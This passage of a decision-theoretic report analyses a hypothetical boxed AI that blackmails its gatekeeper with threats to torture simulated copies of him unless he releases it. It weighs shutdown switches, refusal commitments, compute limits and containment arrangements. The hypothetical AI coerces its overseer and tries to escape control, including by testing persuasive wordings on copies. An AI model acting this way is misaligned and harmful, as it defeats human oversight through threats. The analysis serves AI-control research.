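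The commitment view would reconcile the two sides about a gatekeeper who had committed himself to refusing before the AI spoke. They would still disagree about one who has never considered such threats until he reads this one. On the commitment view, he has no promise to keep, so in the running example he should release the AI. Under updateless reasoning, he should do what he would have committed himself to if he had thought of it earlier. That means refusing, as long as it is rare enough for the AI to threaten people who would refuse.

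## Shutting the AI down at once

A gatekeeper can refuse the AI by shutting it down, and many people who replied to Armstrong's post said they would reset or unplug it. Doing so can also prevent torture that has not begun, end torture that has, and stop the AI from threatening anyone again. A gatekeeper known to do this might never be threatened, but here the AI has already made the threat. As before, q is 1, and calculations without a named source are original to this report.

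### How much torture fits in before the power goes off

Let f be the fraction of the threatened torture that the AI completes before it loses power. If the original and all his copies choose alike,

loss from shutting the AI down = f × N × T

loss from releasing it = L

Shutting the AI down is therefore better when f is below L/(NT). In the running example that limit is 0.001, so the power has to go off before the average copy has suffered one of its thousand years of torture.

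If the AI would kill everyone if released, and a year of torture is as bad as a hundred lost years of life, an impartial gatekeeper facing a trillion copies needs a switch that shuts the AI down before each copy has suffered about 28 hours. The switch also helps an updateless gatekeeper. If it cuts the torture by 99%, the limit on a/b in the running example rises from 0.001 to 0.1, so he can refuse an AI that is much less careful about whom it threatens.

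One commenter imagined an AI with ten million copies that admits it could torture them for only a few subjective days before thermite destroyed it. If each copy suffered for three days, the total would be about 82,000 years, or 82 T. This is far less than the example's L of 1,000, so the gatekeeper should light the thermite.

Another commenter thought that f would be zero, because the AI is waiting for an answer and cannot see the gatekeeper's hand moving towards the plug, so it will lose power before it knows that he has refused. This works only if the AI waits. It could instead set a deadline and treat silence as refusal, or run the copies ahead of the original and start torturing each copy as soon as that copy refuses.

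Armstrong's edit creates a different problem, because an AI that always does what it says would not promise a thousand years of torture if it expected to lose power after ten seconds. If the gatekeeper knows that the AI is trustworthy and has thought about the switch, the threat is evidence that the switch will be too slow. Shutdown is a better reply to an AI that may be exaggerating.

### What the torture would cost to compute

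Three million copies, each tortured for a thousand years, would experience about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ seconds of torture in total. If simulating a brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, carrying out the threat would take about 10³² operations. To finish within ten seconds, the AI would need to perform about 10³¹ operations a second.

The brain figure is very uncertain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10%. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) reports a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ and notes that the question has no canonical answer.

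Carlsmith estimates the computing power needed to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, and a perfect copy of one person may take more. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. Nobody yet knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. One standard model of a neuron, which tracks the flow of ions through its membrane, can take well over a thousand operations per simulated millisecond. Running it for the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons would take about 10¹⁷ operations per simulated second, not counting synapses.

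For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that xAI's Colossus 2, which it expected to be the most powerful AI data centre of 2026, would have the computing power of 1.4 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in AI work, so 1.4 million of them perform about 1.4 × 10²¹. The AI would need about 7 billion times as much to finish in ten seconds. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put all the world's AI chips in January at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. Even these would fall short by a factor of more than 600 million.

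The table shows how much the brain figure matters. The last column adds up the experience of all the copies together.

| Operations a second per brain | Operations a second to finish in ten seconds | Torture that 1.4 million H100s could complete in ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²⁹ | 44 years |
| 10¹⁵ | 10³¹ | 5 months |
| 10¹⁷ | 10³³ | 1.6 days |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁷ | 14 seconds |

Even the first row is only 0.044 T, compared with an L of 1,000. These figures also overstate what the AI can do, because they assume that its chips always run at full speed. Zanichelli and colleagues say that memory and the connections between chips, rather than processing power, now limit simulations of mammalian brains.

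Faster hardware would narrow the gap. The record computing power of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate it would reach 10³¹ operations a second in about 19 years. Energy is another obstacle. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) cites Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for each irreversible operation, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. At 10³¹ operations a second, that is at least 29 gigawatts, nearly three times the 10 gigawatts that The Decoder reports as a lower bound for all the world's AI chips. Real chips use far more energy per operation than this.

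More chips would let the AI torture more copies at once, but would not necessarily make any one copy run faster. To fit a thousand years into ten seconds, a copy has to run about 3 billion times faster than the gatekeeper. Each simulated millisecond then lasts about a third of a picosecond, in which light travels a tenth of a millimetre. A signal could hardly cross a single chip in that time, let alone a data centre. Unless the AI has some very different way of running a mind, a gatekeeper who can cut the power within ten seconds can be fairly sure that f is tiny.

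The same reasoning is much weaker evidence that the gatekeeper is outside the simulation. Replaying five minutes takes about a hundred-millionth of the computation needed to simulate a thousand years of torture. On 1.4 million H100s, at 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain, three million replays would take about eleven minutes, while the torture would take more than 2,000 years. So the AI can give the gatekeeper good reason to think he is a copy long before it could do most of what it threatens. If he is a perfect copy, he remembers the machine's specifications as accurately as the original does and can work this out.

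### A copy has no real switch

If the gatekeeper is a copy, his switch is part of the simulation. When he presses it, the AI treats this as a refusal and starts torturing him. He escapes only if the original gatekeeper presses the real switch in time.

Let s be his credence that the original will do so. If he is a copy and refuses, he loses fT if the original cuts the power and T otherwise:

expected loss for a copy that refuses = T × (1 − s(1 − f))

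Suppose that the gatekeeper is self-interested, a million copies are already running, and f is 0.0001, so that a copy suffers for about five weeks before the power goes off. Under CDT he treats s as fixed when he compares his options. If he expects to release the AI, he should expect the original to release it too. Nobody will then cut the power to save a copy that refuses, so he should release the AI. If he expects to press the switch, he should expect the original to press it too. The million copies then lose only 100 between them, less than the 1,000 that release would cost the original, so he should press it. CDT therefore recommends whichever act he expects to choose, and pressing is better only if he is at least about 99.91% confident that the original will press the switch.

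An impartial causal gatekeeper can also settle on either pressing the switch or releasing the AI, but to press he needs to be only about 50% confident that each of the others will press too. If he is the original, pressing the switch saves any copies that have refused to release the AI, while releasing it would leave them to be tortured.

Under EDT, his choice does not depend on what he already expects. If the copies are perfect, a gatekeeper who presses his switch learns that the original has pressed the real one, so he compares 100 with 1,000 and presses his own. CDT and EDT agreed about him when he had no switch, but they can disagree now because his own suffering depends on what the original does.

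### Torture in advance, later, or by others

An AI that expects to be shut down can try to make sure that a shutdown won't prevent the torture. In Wei Dai's variant, the AI tortures the copies before the original gatekeeper decides, so f is 1 if the AI has had time to finish.

On 1.4 million H100s, at 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain, the AI would need a month of uninterrupted work to complete the torture of about 115 copies, and almost nine months to reach the running example's break-even point of 1,000. It would have to do this before its 23-second conversation with the gatekeeper began, and without its operators noticing that a data centre was busy with something else. But finishing the work in nine months is much less demanding than finishing it in ten seconds, so an AI with a head start can pose a threat that an AI surprised by the shutdown cannot.

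Even if the torture is over, the original gatekeeper has some reason to shut the AI down. One commenter in the thread said that an AI that has done something so cruel once may do it many more times. The AI also needs to persuade someone only once to get free, so if each threat has a 1% chance of working, a hundred threats have a 63% chance of freeing it.

The AI can also promise to torture the copies later, if it escapes by another route. Let e be the probability that it escapes after a shutdown and keeps this promise. The expected loss from shutting it down, ignoring any torture before the power goes off, is then e(L + NT), because an escape also does the damage L that the gatekeeper was trying to prevent. Shutdown is better when

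e < L / (L + NT)

which in the running example is about 0.1%. Switching off a machine and leaving it in a cupboard may not make escape that unlikely. Erasing every copy of the AI would do much more, though someone might still build it again.

One commenter compared this promise to a young Stalin offering to spare a man's family in return for help rising to power. Its credibility depends on how powerful the AI is likely to become, and on whether the AI would still carry it out after escaping, when torturing the copies would no longer help it get out. Armstrong's trustworthy AI would do so because it had said it would. For any other AI, the gatekeeper needs some further reason to believe the promise.

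The boxed AI could also claim that other AIs will punish the gatekeeper on its behalf. The commenter who raised this suggested they might do so because they shared its goals, or because they would all benefit if people generally released AIs. Shutting down the boxed AI would not stop them, so the gatekeeper has to compare NT, multiplied by the probability that they will punish him, with L. In the running example, he should refuse if he puts that probability below one in a thousand.

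He has little evidence that such allies exist, and the boxed AI can't commit them to anything. Other powerful AIs might instead want rivals to stay in their boxes, and could torture copies of gatekeepers who give in. Unless he has reason to think the allies are more numerous or more determined, the two possibilities roughly cancel out. Delayed punishment is harder to dismiss, because the AI making the threat is the one that would carry it out.

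### Ending the copies, or saving them

If the copies are people, shutting the AI down may kill them. Let D be the badness of ending one copy's existence. The loss from shutdown is then N × (fT + D). In the running example, even an instantaneous shutdown would be worse than releasing the AI if D were more than 0.001, the badness of one year of torture. Many people would say that losing the rest of one's life is worse than a year of torture.

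However, D counts against shutdown only if the copies would otherwise live on, and the AI has not promised to keep running the copies that release it. A commenter pointed out that the AI would probably stop simulating them to save processing power. In that case they die whichever option the gatekeeper chooses, so D doesn't affect the comparison. If the AI makes the copies only after a refusal, shutting it down quickly enough also prevents them from existing.

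Even if the AI would have let the copies live, their loss may be small compared with L. A million copies, each with 40 years left to live, would lose 40 million years in total, and an AI that killed everyone would take 8,000 times as many.

How much each copy loses is also in dispute. If Alexander is right that identical minds are a single stream of experience, stopping the copies ends nobody's life as long as the original survives and torture has not yet made the copies differ from him. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, lists the difficulty of distinguishing systems that people can clone or fork among the obstacles to counting digital minds, and adds that the number of individuals may be a poor guide to how much welfare is at stake. So N may be the wrong number to multiply D by.

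The copies' consent also matters. One commenter said he would rather several million of himself die than have each tortured for a thousand years, and another said that the copies "also get a vote". If they are perfect copies of a gatekeeper who chooses shutdown, each has pressed his own switch, knowing that he was almost certainly inside the machine. This is better evidence of consent than a rescuer usually has, although a copy may have pressed the switch only because he thought he might be the original.

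Another proposal in the thread would avoid killing anyone by having the gatekeeper save the contents of the AI's memory instead of just ending its program. People with better computers could later find the copies in the saved memory, restart them and give them lives good enough to make up for what they had suffered. The gatekeeper would have to halt the processors but leave the power on until the memory was saved, since ordinary working memory loses its contents without power. No time would pass for the copies while they were stopped.

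Running the copies would probably be harder than storing them. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the memory of a human cortex at about 10¹⁵ bytes and the world's data at roughly 2 × 10²³ bytes in 2024. A million entirely different minds would equal about half a percent of that data, and minds that had diverged for only a few minutes should need much less storage. If each copy needed 10¹⁵ operations a second, giving a million copies 40 years of life would occupy 1.4 million H100s for almost 29 years.

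The gatekeeper would also rely on other people to use those resources, possibly long after his death. A good life may compensate a copy for a few weeks of torture, but people who think no amount of happiness can make up for torture will deny that it compensates for a thousand years. The saved memory contains the AI too, so unless someone can extract the copies without running it, rescuing them requires switching it on again, which raises the probability e that it escapes and carries out its threat.

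## Keeping a standing policy of refusal

Yudkowsky commented on Armstrong's post that he always presses "Reset" in situations like this, and so will never find himself in one. When Wei Dai pointed out that the AI could already have tortured the copies, Yudkowsky replied that any AI that knew him well enough to simulate him would know he would switch it off at once, so it would have no reason to make the threat or carry it out. He wasn't relying on pressing the button before the torture could happen. As before, q is 1, and calculations without a named source are original to this report.

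Pressing "Reset" deters threats better than refusing and walking away. An AI that loses nothing by trying will threaten almost anyone, but a boxed AI that hopes to escape later by other means has something to lose. Suppose it cares only about getting out, and has a 10% chance of doing so eventually if it keeps quiet. If the gatekeeper resets any AI that threatens him, the AI gives up that 10% chance by making the threat, and gets out only if he gives in. It should therefore threaten him only if it thinks he is more than 10% likely to give in.

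The gatekeeper in the earlier example was safe only if the AI was 99.9% sure he would refuse. Here 90% is enough. But if the AI expects its operators to erase it that evening anyway, it loses nothing by being reset, so the reset button doesn't deter it.

### What the policy needs

Yudkowsky's argument depends on four conditions:

1. The AI can predict what this gatekeeper will do.
2. It makes threats only when it expects to gain by them.
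3. He settled his policy before the AI decided whether to threaten him, and the AI takes that policy as given.
4. He will keep to the policy when he reads the threat.

The first three make the AI unlikely to threaten someone who would refuse, and the fourth ensures that the gatekeeper would refuse. In the running example, the policy is worth having for an impartial gatekeeper if the AI is less than a thousandth as likely to threaten him as it would be if he were known to give in.

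One commenter concluded that an AI that threatens a gatekeeper with a policy of refusal must be either suicidal or unable to simulate him. If it can't simulate him, he isn't one of its copies and has little to fear. But the AI may instead have committed to threatening everyone, or it may have noticed that his resolve is weaker than he thinks. The threat tells him that one of the conditions for deterrence has probably failed, but not which one.

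### Binding himself beforehand

A gatekeeper who follows CDT can accept all of this. As long as the AI has not yet predicted his answer, binding himself now to refuse can cause it not to threaten him. CDT therefore recommends measures such as asking engineers to wire the terminal so that any message containing a threat cuts the power before he can reply.

Simply resolving to refuse is harder for him. In the running example, where the AI has already started the copies, a causal gatekeeper who reads the threat does better by giving in, whatever he resolved earlier. He can foresee this the day before, and so can an AI that simulates him.

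In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Gregory Kavka (1978) finds the same difficulty in nuclear deterrence. He imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because its rival's spies would probably discover a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. Kavka argues that the nation is still right to form the intention. This contradicts a principle he finds at least implicit in Aquinas, Kant and many others, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. The principle leaves out what he calls the "autonomous effects" of an intention, which can change what other people do even if nobody acts on it.

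Kavka then argues that a rational and morally good agent cannot form this intention, and calls such an agent "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". An agent who would retaliate despite conclusive moral reasons against it either doesn't treat those reasons as conclusive for him, in which case he isn't moral, or does and acts against them, in which case he isn't rational. He can pledge to retaliate, but Kavka says this is only trying to form the intention. A rational intention has to rest on reasons for doing the thing intended, and this agent has reasons only for intending it.

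The gatekeeper is in this position only for a narrow range of stakes. In Kavka's cases, acting on the intention must be wrong, but it must do no more than roughly as much harm as the intention is meant to prevent. If an impartial gatekeeper faces an AI that would kill everyone, with L at 3.2 million as before, there is no paradox with a million copies, because refusing does less harm than giving in. With four million, refusing does somewhat more harm, and he is in much the same position as Kavka's nation.

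Kavka's argument for forming the intention does not cover the running example, where refusing does a thousand times as much harm as giving in.

### Whether to act on a useful commitment

Kavka later reduced the problem to a toxin puzzle, which the philosopher David Gauthier tries to solve. In the version in Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994), a wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in your bank account at midnight if he believes you sincerely intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at detecting intentions, and he pays for the intention alone, so by morning you have nothing to gain by drinking. Kavka thinks drinking it would be irrational, which makes it hard for a rational person to form the intention and get the money.

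Gauthier thinks a rational person would drink the toxin. He points out that most people would agree to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in their mouth that released the toxin at eight, if that was what it took to convince the scholar. Deciding to drink it has the same result without the unpleasant night. His rule is roughly that an agent should keep a commitment if doing so leaves him better off than never having made one. Someone who drinks the toxin passes this test, because he is ill for a day but has a million dollars.

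The same rule supports keeping many promises. A farmer whose crops ripen first can get his neighbour's help by sincerely promising to help in return. He is better off keeping his word than he would have been harvesting alone, even if he is about to retire to Florida and will never see the neighbour again.

Threats usually fail the test. *Credible Commitments* says that a threat burdens the person making it if it fails to influence the opponent, while a promise does so if it succeeds. Someone who carries out a failed threat is therefore normally worse off than if he had never made it. Gauthier had earlier defended a stronger rule, close to the updateless one, that an agent should carry out any commitment that was rational to make, provided that circumstances are as he foresaw, and had used it to defend nuclear deterrence. In *Assure and Threaten* he withdraws that defence, because an agent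 whose threat fails learns that making it was not to his advantage.

Giving up the stronger rule can prevent worthwhile exchanges. In one of Gauthier's examples, exchanging help with a neighbour has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to a farmer and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, while working alone is worth 5. The exchange has an expected value of 6.4, so a promise to return the neighbour's help looks worth making. But if the farmer is unlucky, keeping the promise will leave him worse off than if he had never made it. Without the stronger rule, the most he can sincerely promise is to help if he is lucky. That promise is worth 8 to the neighbour, who gets 9 by working alone and so declines.

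Gauthier's remedy is to let agents assess whole policies. A firm can reasonably retaliate against one price-cutting competitor at a loss if its policy of retaliating has left it better off overall. He makes an exception for what he calls apocalyptic threats, where the agent would lose more if the threat failed than it could expect to gain from the whole policy.

In the running example, an impartial gatekeeper's refusal is apocalyptic in this sense. Without a policy of refusing, he would have given in and lost 1,000, whereas keeping to the policy once threatened means a loss of 1,000,000. The policy would be justified only if it had already saved him from a thousand losses of 1,000. Under Gauthier's rule he should give in, and since he can foresee this, he can't sincerely adopt the policy. A quick reset might reduce the torture enough to make refusing the better choice, but then he wouldn't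 need a policy.

The philosopher Derek Parfit looks at commitment from the victim's side in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). He imagines two people on a desert island who can see each other's real dispositions. One tries to enslave the other by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. The victim can stay free only by becoming a "threat-ignorer", and he does. Then the bomber, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

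Gauthier once accepted that the victim should ignore this threat too, but he later held that an agent need not act on a disposition that has turned out to make his life go worse. In reply, Parfit changes the story so that the victim's disposition saved his life some time ago, and he has therefore gained from it overall. A rescue party has also just landed, so the victim would soon be free if he handed over the coconut. On Gauthier's revised view, it would still be rational for the victim to keep the coconut and die.

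Parfit concludes that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. In an example he credits to the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, seeing that threats are now useless, gets ready to leave. Taking the drug was rational even though it leads the man to act irrationally, such as by burning his own manuscripts. Parfit describes such acts as "merely the unwelcome side-effects" of a useful state.

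Gauthier also argued that people do better if they believe his theory. Parfit replies that a demon could reward people for believing that rational acts require a pink bow tie, and this would not make the belief true. *On the Rationalist Solution* sides with Parfit on the toxin puzzle, arguing that a rational intention to drink the toxin does not make drinking it rational, and that forming an intention is not a promise to oneself that one has to keep.

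Parfit seems to be right about rationality, but the AI's decision to make the threat depends on whether the gatekeeper would refuse, not on whether refusing would be rational. The dispute matters to the gatekeeper because it affects how he can make himself refuse. If he agrees with Parfit, he can't rely on good intentions and needs something like the drug or the wired terminal. If he accepts Gauthier's earlier view, he may be able to rely on his resolve. Either way he risks the fate of the man with the coconut, because the AI may threaten him by mistake and still carry out the threat when he refuses.

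### When the AI commits itself first

The policy also fails if the AI has committed to threatening everyone, whatever their policies. A commenter in the thread pointed out that if a person has also committed to refusing, the AI would carry out the threat and both would be worse off. The table gives an impartial gatekeeper's losses in the running example.

| | The AI threatens only people who would give in | The AI has committed itself to threatening everyone |
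|---|---|---|
| He would give in | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| He has committed himself to refusing | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The gatekeeper should again commit himself only if he thinks the chance that the AI has already committed itself is below one in a thousand. The AI faces a similar gamble, because committing itself gains it nothing against a gatekeeper who is certain to refuse. Each side does best if it commits itself first and the other finds out in time. The commenter suggested that anyone who ever expects to blackmail someone should publicly commit now to ignoring all commitments to refuse.

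Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, generalises this to all "consequentialists", meaning agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, even when someone's malice produced the options they face. He describes them as bullies because they threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and as cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation. They are like drivers in a game of Chicken, where two cars head towards each other and the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but both crash if they throw out their wheels at once.

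According to *The Commitment Races problem*, an agent goes first in such a race if it commits itself before it learns what the other has done. Even if the gatekeeper adopts his policy years before anyone builds the AI, the AI can still go first in Kokotajlo's sense by committing itself to threatening everyone before it considers how any gatekeeper would respond.

Kokotajlo worries that agents in this position will commit themselves too early. They would make better commitments if they thought for longer, but they might then learn of someone else's commitment and have to give way to it. He thinks the danger is greater for machines, which can bind themselves by altering their own code. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless, and he is now glad that he couldn't commit himself to anything. He is certain that the stakes justify much more thought about commitment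 races, though not that the races are a big problem.

The argument continued in 2025 and 2026. The title of a LessWrong post from April 2025 calls commitment races a technical problem that a superintelligence can easily solve. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off. One LessWrong contributor thought there might be no simple decision procedure that copes well with many agents who can study one another and make commitments. The contributor also thought most humans might do better than the best simple one.

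Another contributor recommended treating the choice of a decision theory as a strategic move. An agent that always gives way to stubborn opponents encourages them to be stubborn. It can encourage fairness instead by giving its best terms to opponents who do their part in a fair outcome. A gatekeeper can apply this by letting a well-behaved AI keep running. The better the AI's prospects if it makes no threats, the more it risks by threatening a gatekeeper who would reset it.

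### Refusing to look

A commitment can influence only someone who knows about it, so the gatekeeper might try to avoid learning about the AI's commitment. One commenter thought that most people couldn't follow a proof that an AI had bound itself, or be sure that the proof contained no deliberate flaw, and could refuse to read it. The commenter then realised that an AI could refuse to look too, and asked why anyone would work to check an opponent's commitment when they would be better off if the opponent couldn't make one.

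Someone answered that the AI might already have committed to carrying out the threat against anyone who refuses to inspect its code. The first commenter agreed that a person who believed this would inspect the code, but asked how the person would have come to believe it rather than the opposite, since he could only find out whether the AI punishes people for not inspecting the code by inspecting it. Another commenter planned to run away screaming whenever anything offered him evidence that it could simulate him perfectly.

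Armstrong's edit rules out this defence, because the gatekeeper then already knows that the threat is genuine. Without the edit, he has an advantage because the AI can check his commitment by simulating him, while he has no comparable way to check the AI's. The AI could avoid simulating him before making the threat. But it needs copies of him to carry the threat out, and the first copy's refusal would show it that he is disposed to refuse. It could then call off the torture, unless it had already bound itself to go ahead.

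### People like him who would give in

One commenter replied to Yudkowsky that the AI could simulate many people who were very like him but did not press "Reset". The commenter acknowledged that this would give Yudkowsky little reason to think he was in the box, but warned that it "could still get ugly".

In Armstrong's version, the AI tortures only the copies that refuse, so near-copies who give in are not harmed. These near-copies give the AI leverage over the original only if it tortures them anyway. In that case they are hostages, and an impartial gatekeeper has to weigh their suffering against L, however sure he is that he isn't one of them. A self-interested gatekeeper can ignore them if he can trust his own resolve. But until the moment comes, some of them may be just as confident that they will press the button, so his confidence alone does not distinguish him from them.

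Another commenter pointed out that an AI able to run millions of copies of the gatekeeper can also use them to find out, by trial and error, exactly what to say. Suppose each wording has one chance in 100,000 of persuading him. If the AI tries a million wordings, each on a fresh copy, it should find about ten that work. The message it sends him may not be a threat, so a policy of refusing threats would not protect him.

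### Threats and offers

Yudkowsky proposed a more general rule in the thread, ignoring all threats of blackmail but responding to offers of positive-sum trades, which benefit both sides. He thought this was obviously correct but said he didn't know how to derive it. But the same proposal can count as either a threat or an offer. Commenters gave the example of a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Someone who could make 1,000 paperclips and offers it 100 could equally be described as threatening to withhold 900.

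One suggestion was to look at the other side's motives. Suppose an AI is already torturing a billion simulated beings and offers to stop in return for something. If it started in order to extract a concession, this is blackmail, and one should refuse. If it started because it enjoys torture, stopping is a real sacrifice, and one should accept. One reply was that this test could require looking arbitrarily far into the past, because the AI might have decided a billion years ago to enjoy torture so that it would have better material for blackmail.

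Gauthier discusses only threats that the threatener would rather not carry out. The boxed AI's threat qualifies if torturing copies only takes up computing power it could use to plan its next attempt. An AI that enjoyed torture would not be making a threat in this sense.

Wei Dai proposed defining threats and offers relative to a baseline, which is what would happen if each side went about its own business without trying to influence the other. A threat would then be a proposal to make someone worse off than the baseline, and an offer a proposal to make them better off. Dai worried about negotiations between an AI that cares about people and one that doesn't, because the second can threaten to torture simulated people and the first has no comparable threat to make. He compared this to a negotiation in which one side holds a hundred hostages and the other holds one.

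Another commenter conceded that one could sometimes work out what one party would do if the other disappeared. But the other party has not disappeared, and the commenter saw no reason to choose this hypothetical over others as the baseline. On this view, the idea that doing nothing is the default is only a human intuition. Dai replied that a baseline could be hypothetical, but admitted that he had only intuition to support his choice of this one.

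Under Dai's baseline, the torture counts as a threat, as expected, because the AI would have no reason to torture copies of a gatekeeper who wasn't there. The baseline for the AI is much less clear. If the gatekeeper and his colleagues had never existed, nobody would have built the AI. If they had built it and then disappeared, it might already be free, and it could then argue that the box and the reset button are threats against it.

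Kokotajlo describes how such disagreements could lock two AIs into all-out war. Each AI commits itself to punishing bullies severely, but they define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Suppose two parties are dividing $100, and the first has no use for more than $50. Nash's solution gives the first party $50, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives it about $33. If that party demands $50, the AI using Nash's solution would consider the demand fair, but the other would the treat it as bullying.

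The gatekeeper can avoid drawing this line by adopting a narrower rule, that he will never release the AI because of anything it says. This rule also covers the endless euphoria that Vice's AI promises to simulated beings who open its box. That promise counts as an offer by Dai's baseline, but it can tempt a self-interested gatekeeper just as the torture can frighten him. But under this rule he would also turn down good trades and ignore a true warning of a catastrophe that only the AI could prevent.

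### What a person can arrange

One commenter said he would answer the threat with thermite. A joking reply has the AI apologise for mistaking him for Dave and ask him to send Dave back. An AI that is refused can try someone else, so a policy of refusal protects the world only if everyone who can release the AI on their own has one. If any one of five people can release it, and each has an independent 10% chance of giving in, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. If all five have to agree, the chance of release is one in 100,000.

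However, the five decisions may not be independent, because the AI can threaten copies of all five people at once. Sharing the decision also weakens each person's reason to refuse. If the AI would kill everyone, with L at 3.2 million and a million copies of each person, an impartial causal gatekeeper who decides alone should refuse. But suppose he is one of five and thinks there is a 1% chance that the other four will all vote for release. The expected harm of his own vote for release, if he is the original, then falls from 3.2 million to 32,000. He still thinks he is probably a copy who will suffer for refusing, so he should now vote for release. If all five think this way, they let the AI out.

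A safer arrangement gives nobody who reads the AI's messages any power to release it. The person at the terminal can only switch it off, and a separate group that never hears from it decides whether to let it out. The AI then gains nothing by threatening the person at the terminal, unless it can use him to influence the group. Perfect copies of him would also believe that they cannot release it. The arrangement binds him more firmly than a private resolution to refuse, and he does not have to decide whether Gauthier or Parfit is right. If the policy turns out to be a mistake, the group can still change its mind, slowly and without anyone threatening it.

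Operators can also choose gatekeepers who would refuse on principle. One commenter recommended making sure Dave believes in absolute moral rules and doesn't judge acts by their consequences. A person who thinks releasing the AI is wrong in itself has a reason to refuse at the moment of choice, so he avoids Kavka's difficulty about forming the intention to refuse.

Another commenter asked why anyone would give the AI a precise scan of the gatekeeper's brain. Without one, the AI probably couldn't make perfect copies, but it would also be less able to predict that the gatekeeper would refuse. Operators who withhold the scan should therefore tell the AI that the gatekeeper cannot release it and will reset it if it makes a threat.

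## Disbelieving the simulations

If the operators withhold the brain scan, the gatekeeper also has a reason to think the AI is bluffing. Many commenters on Armstrong's post thought Dave could ignore the threat for similar reasons. So q, the prior probability that the threat is genuine, is now below 1. Calculations without a named source are again original to this report.

For the threat to be genuine, three claims have to be true:

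1. The AI can make conscious copies of this particular person from what it knows about him.
2. It has made them, or will.
3. It will torture the copies that refuse.

q is the probability of the first claim, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given both. A gatekeeper who puts these at 50%, 20% and 10% has a q of 1%. He doesn't think any of the claims absurd, but he is 99% sure that they are not all true.

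### Whether the AI could copy him

Armstrong's AI has talked to Dave for 23 seconds, in which Dave, at 80 words a minute, could have typed about thirty words, or fewer than 200 characters. A commenter compared reconstructing a person from small talk to compressing a high-definition film into a few hundred bytes. Another thought the AI would need molecular-level access to Dave's brain. Someone else asked how anyone could build consciousness and pain out of algorithms. If nobody can, simulated copies would feel nothing, and the gatekeeper, who does feel, is certainly outside the box.

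The usual reply is that a copy doesn't have to be accurate. One commenter first argued that the AI knew too little to reproduce his experiences, then realised that it might have invented the experiences he was having. An inaccurate copy can't compare himself with the original. If the real Dave grew up in Perth but the copy remembers growing up in Leeds, the copy will believe that Dave grew up in Leeds. He may also remember, wrongly, that the AI never had a scan of his brain.

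This reply weakens the AI's argument, because a man with invented memories is not in Dave's situation. Elga's principle therefore doesn't require the gatekeeper to think himself as likely to be that man as to be Dave. The idea that the AI made up his past is closer to the idea that he is a brain in a vat, which he can reasonably think very unlikely. The AI's message gives him some reason to take the idea more seriously than usual, but he can no longer become nearly certain that he is simulated just by counting copies.

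Another commenter pointed out that a human could make the same threat. He could promise to imagine your life up to the moment you decide whether to give him $100, and to imagine torturing you if you refuse. If copies don't have to be accurate, it doesn't matter that he knows little about you. Few people would pay, presumably because they don't believe imagining a person creates someone who can suffer. The AI's threat is more worrying only because its simulations are more likely to be conscious.

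### Whether it has made any copies

The AI can claim in a line of text to have made the copies, but running them would take a great deal of computing power, and the gatekeeper can't check whether it has. One commenter argued that the AI might as well say it was torturing millions of people without doing so. Another thought that no proof could help, since it would always be more likely that the AI had outsmarted its gatekeeper than that the copies existed.

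The message is weak evidence that the threat is real, because a bluffing AI would send the same one. If only one in a hundred AIs that send this message would make the copies and carry out the threat, a gatekeeper who reads it should start with q, the probability that the threat is real, at 1%.

Some commenters took the absence of torture as a sign that they were outside the box, but the AI has reason to leave copies alone until they have answered. One reasoned that if he were in the box, the AI would already be torturing him, because he would give in within ten seconds. But a copy's surrender is useless to the AI, which benefits from copies only while their experience matches the original's. Another commenter would order the AI to torture him for a minute immediately, by means it could not use on anyone outside, and would release it if it succeeded and delete it if it failed. If the threat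 is genuine, all N + 1 people demand this test and feel nothing, and the copies that then try to delete the AI have refused its demand.

Another argument in the thread was that each simulated gatekeeper hears the threat from a simulated AI. These AIs can't all be running simulations of their own without an infinite regress, so most AIs that make the claim are making it falsely. This doesn't reassure the gatekeeper, because the AIs making false claims are simulated and so are the gatekeepers they talk to.

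### Why it would torture anyone who had refused

Suppose the copies exist and the original gatekeeper refuses to release the AI. One commenter thought it obvious that the AI would not then spend its limited processing time on torture, which would gain it nothing, when it could be planning its next attempt. Another reasoned that if the threat works, the AI has no need to torture anyone, and if it fails, the operators reset the AI or it tries something else.

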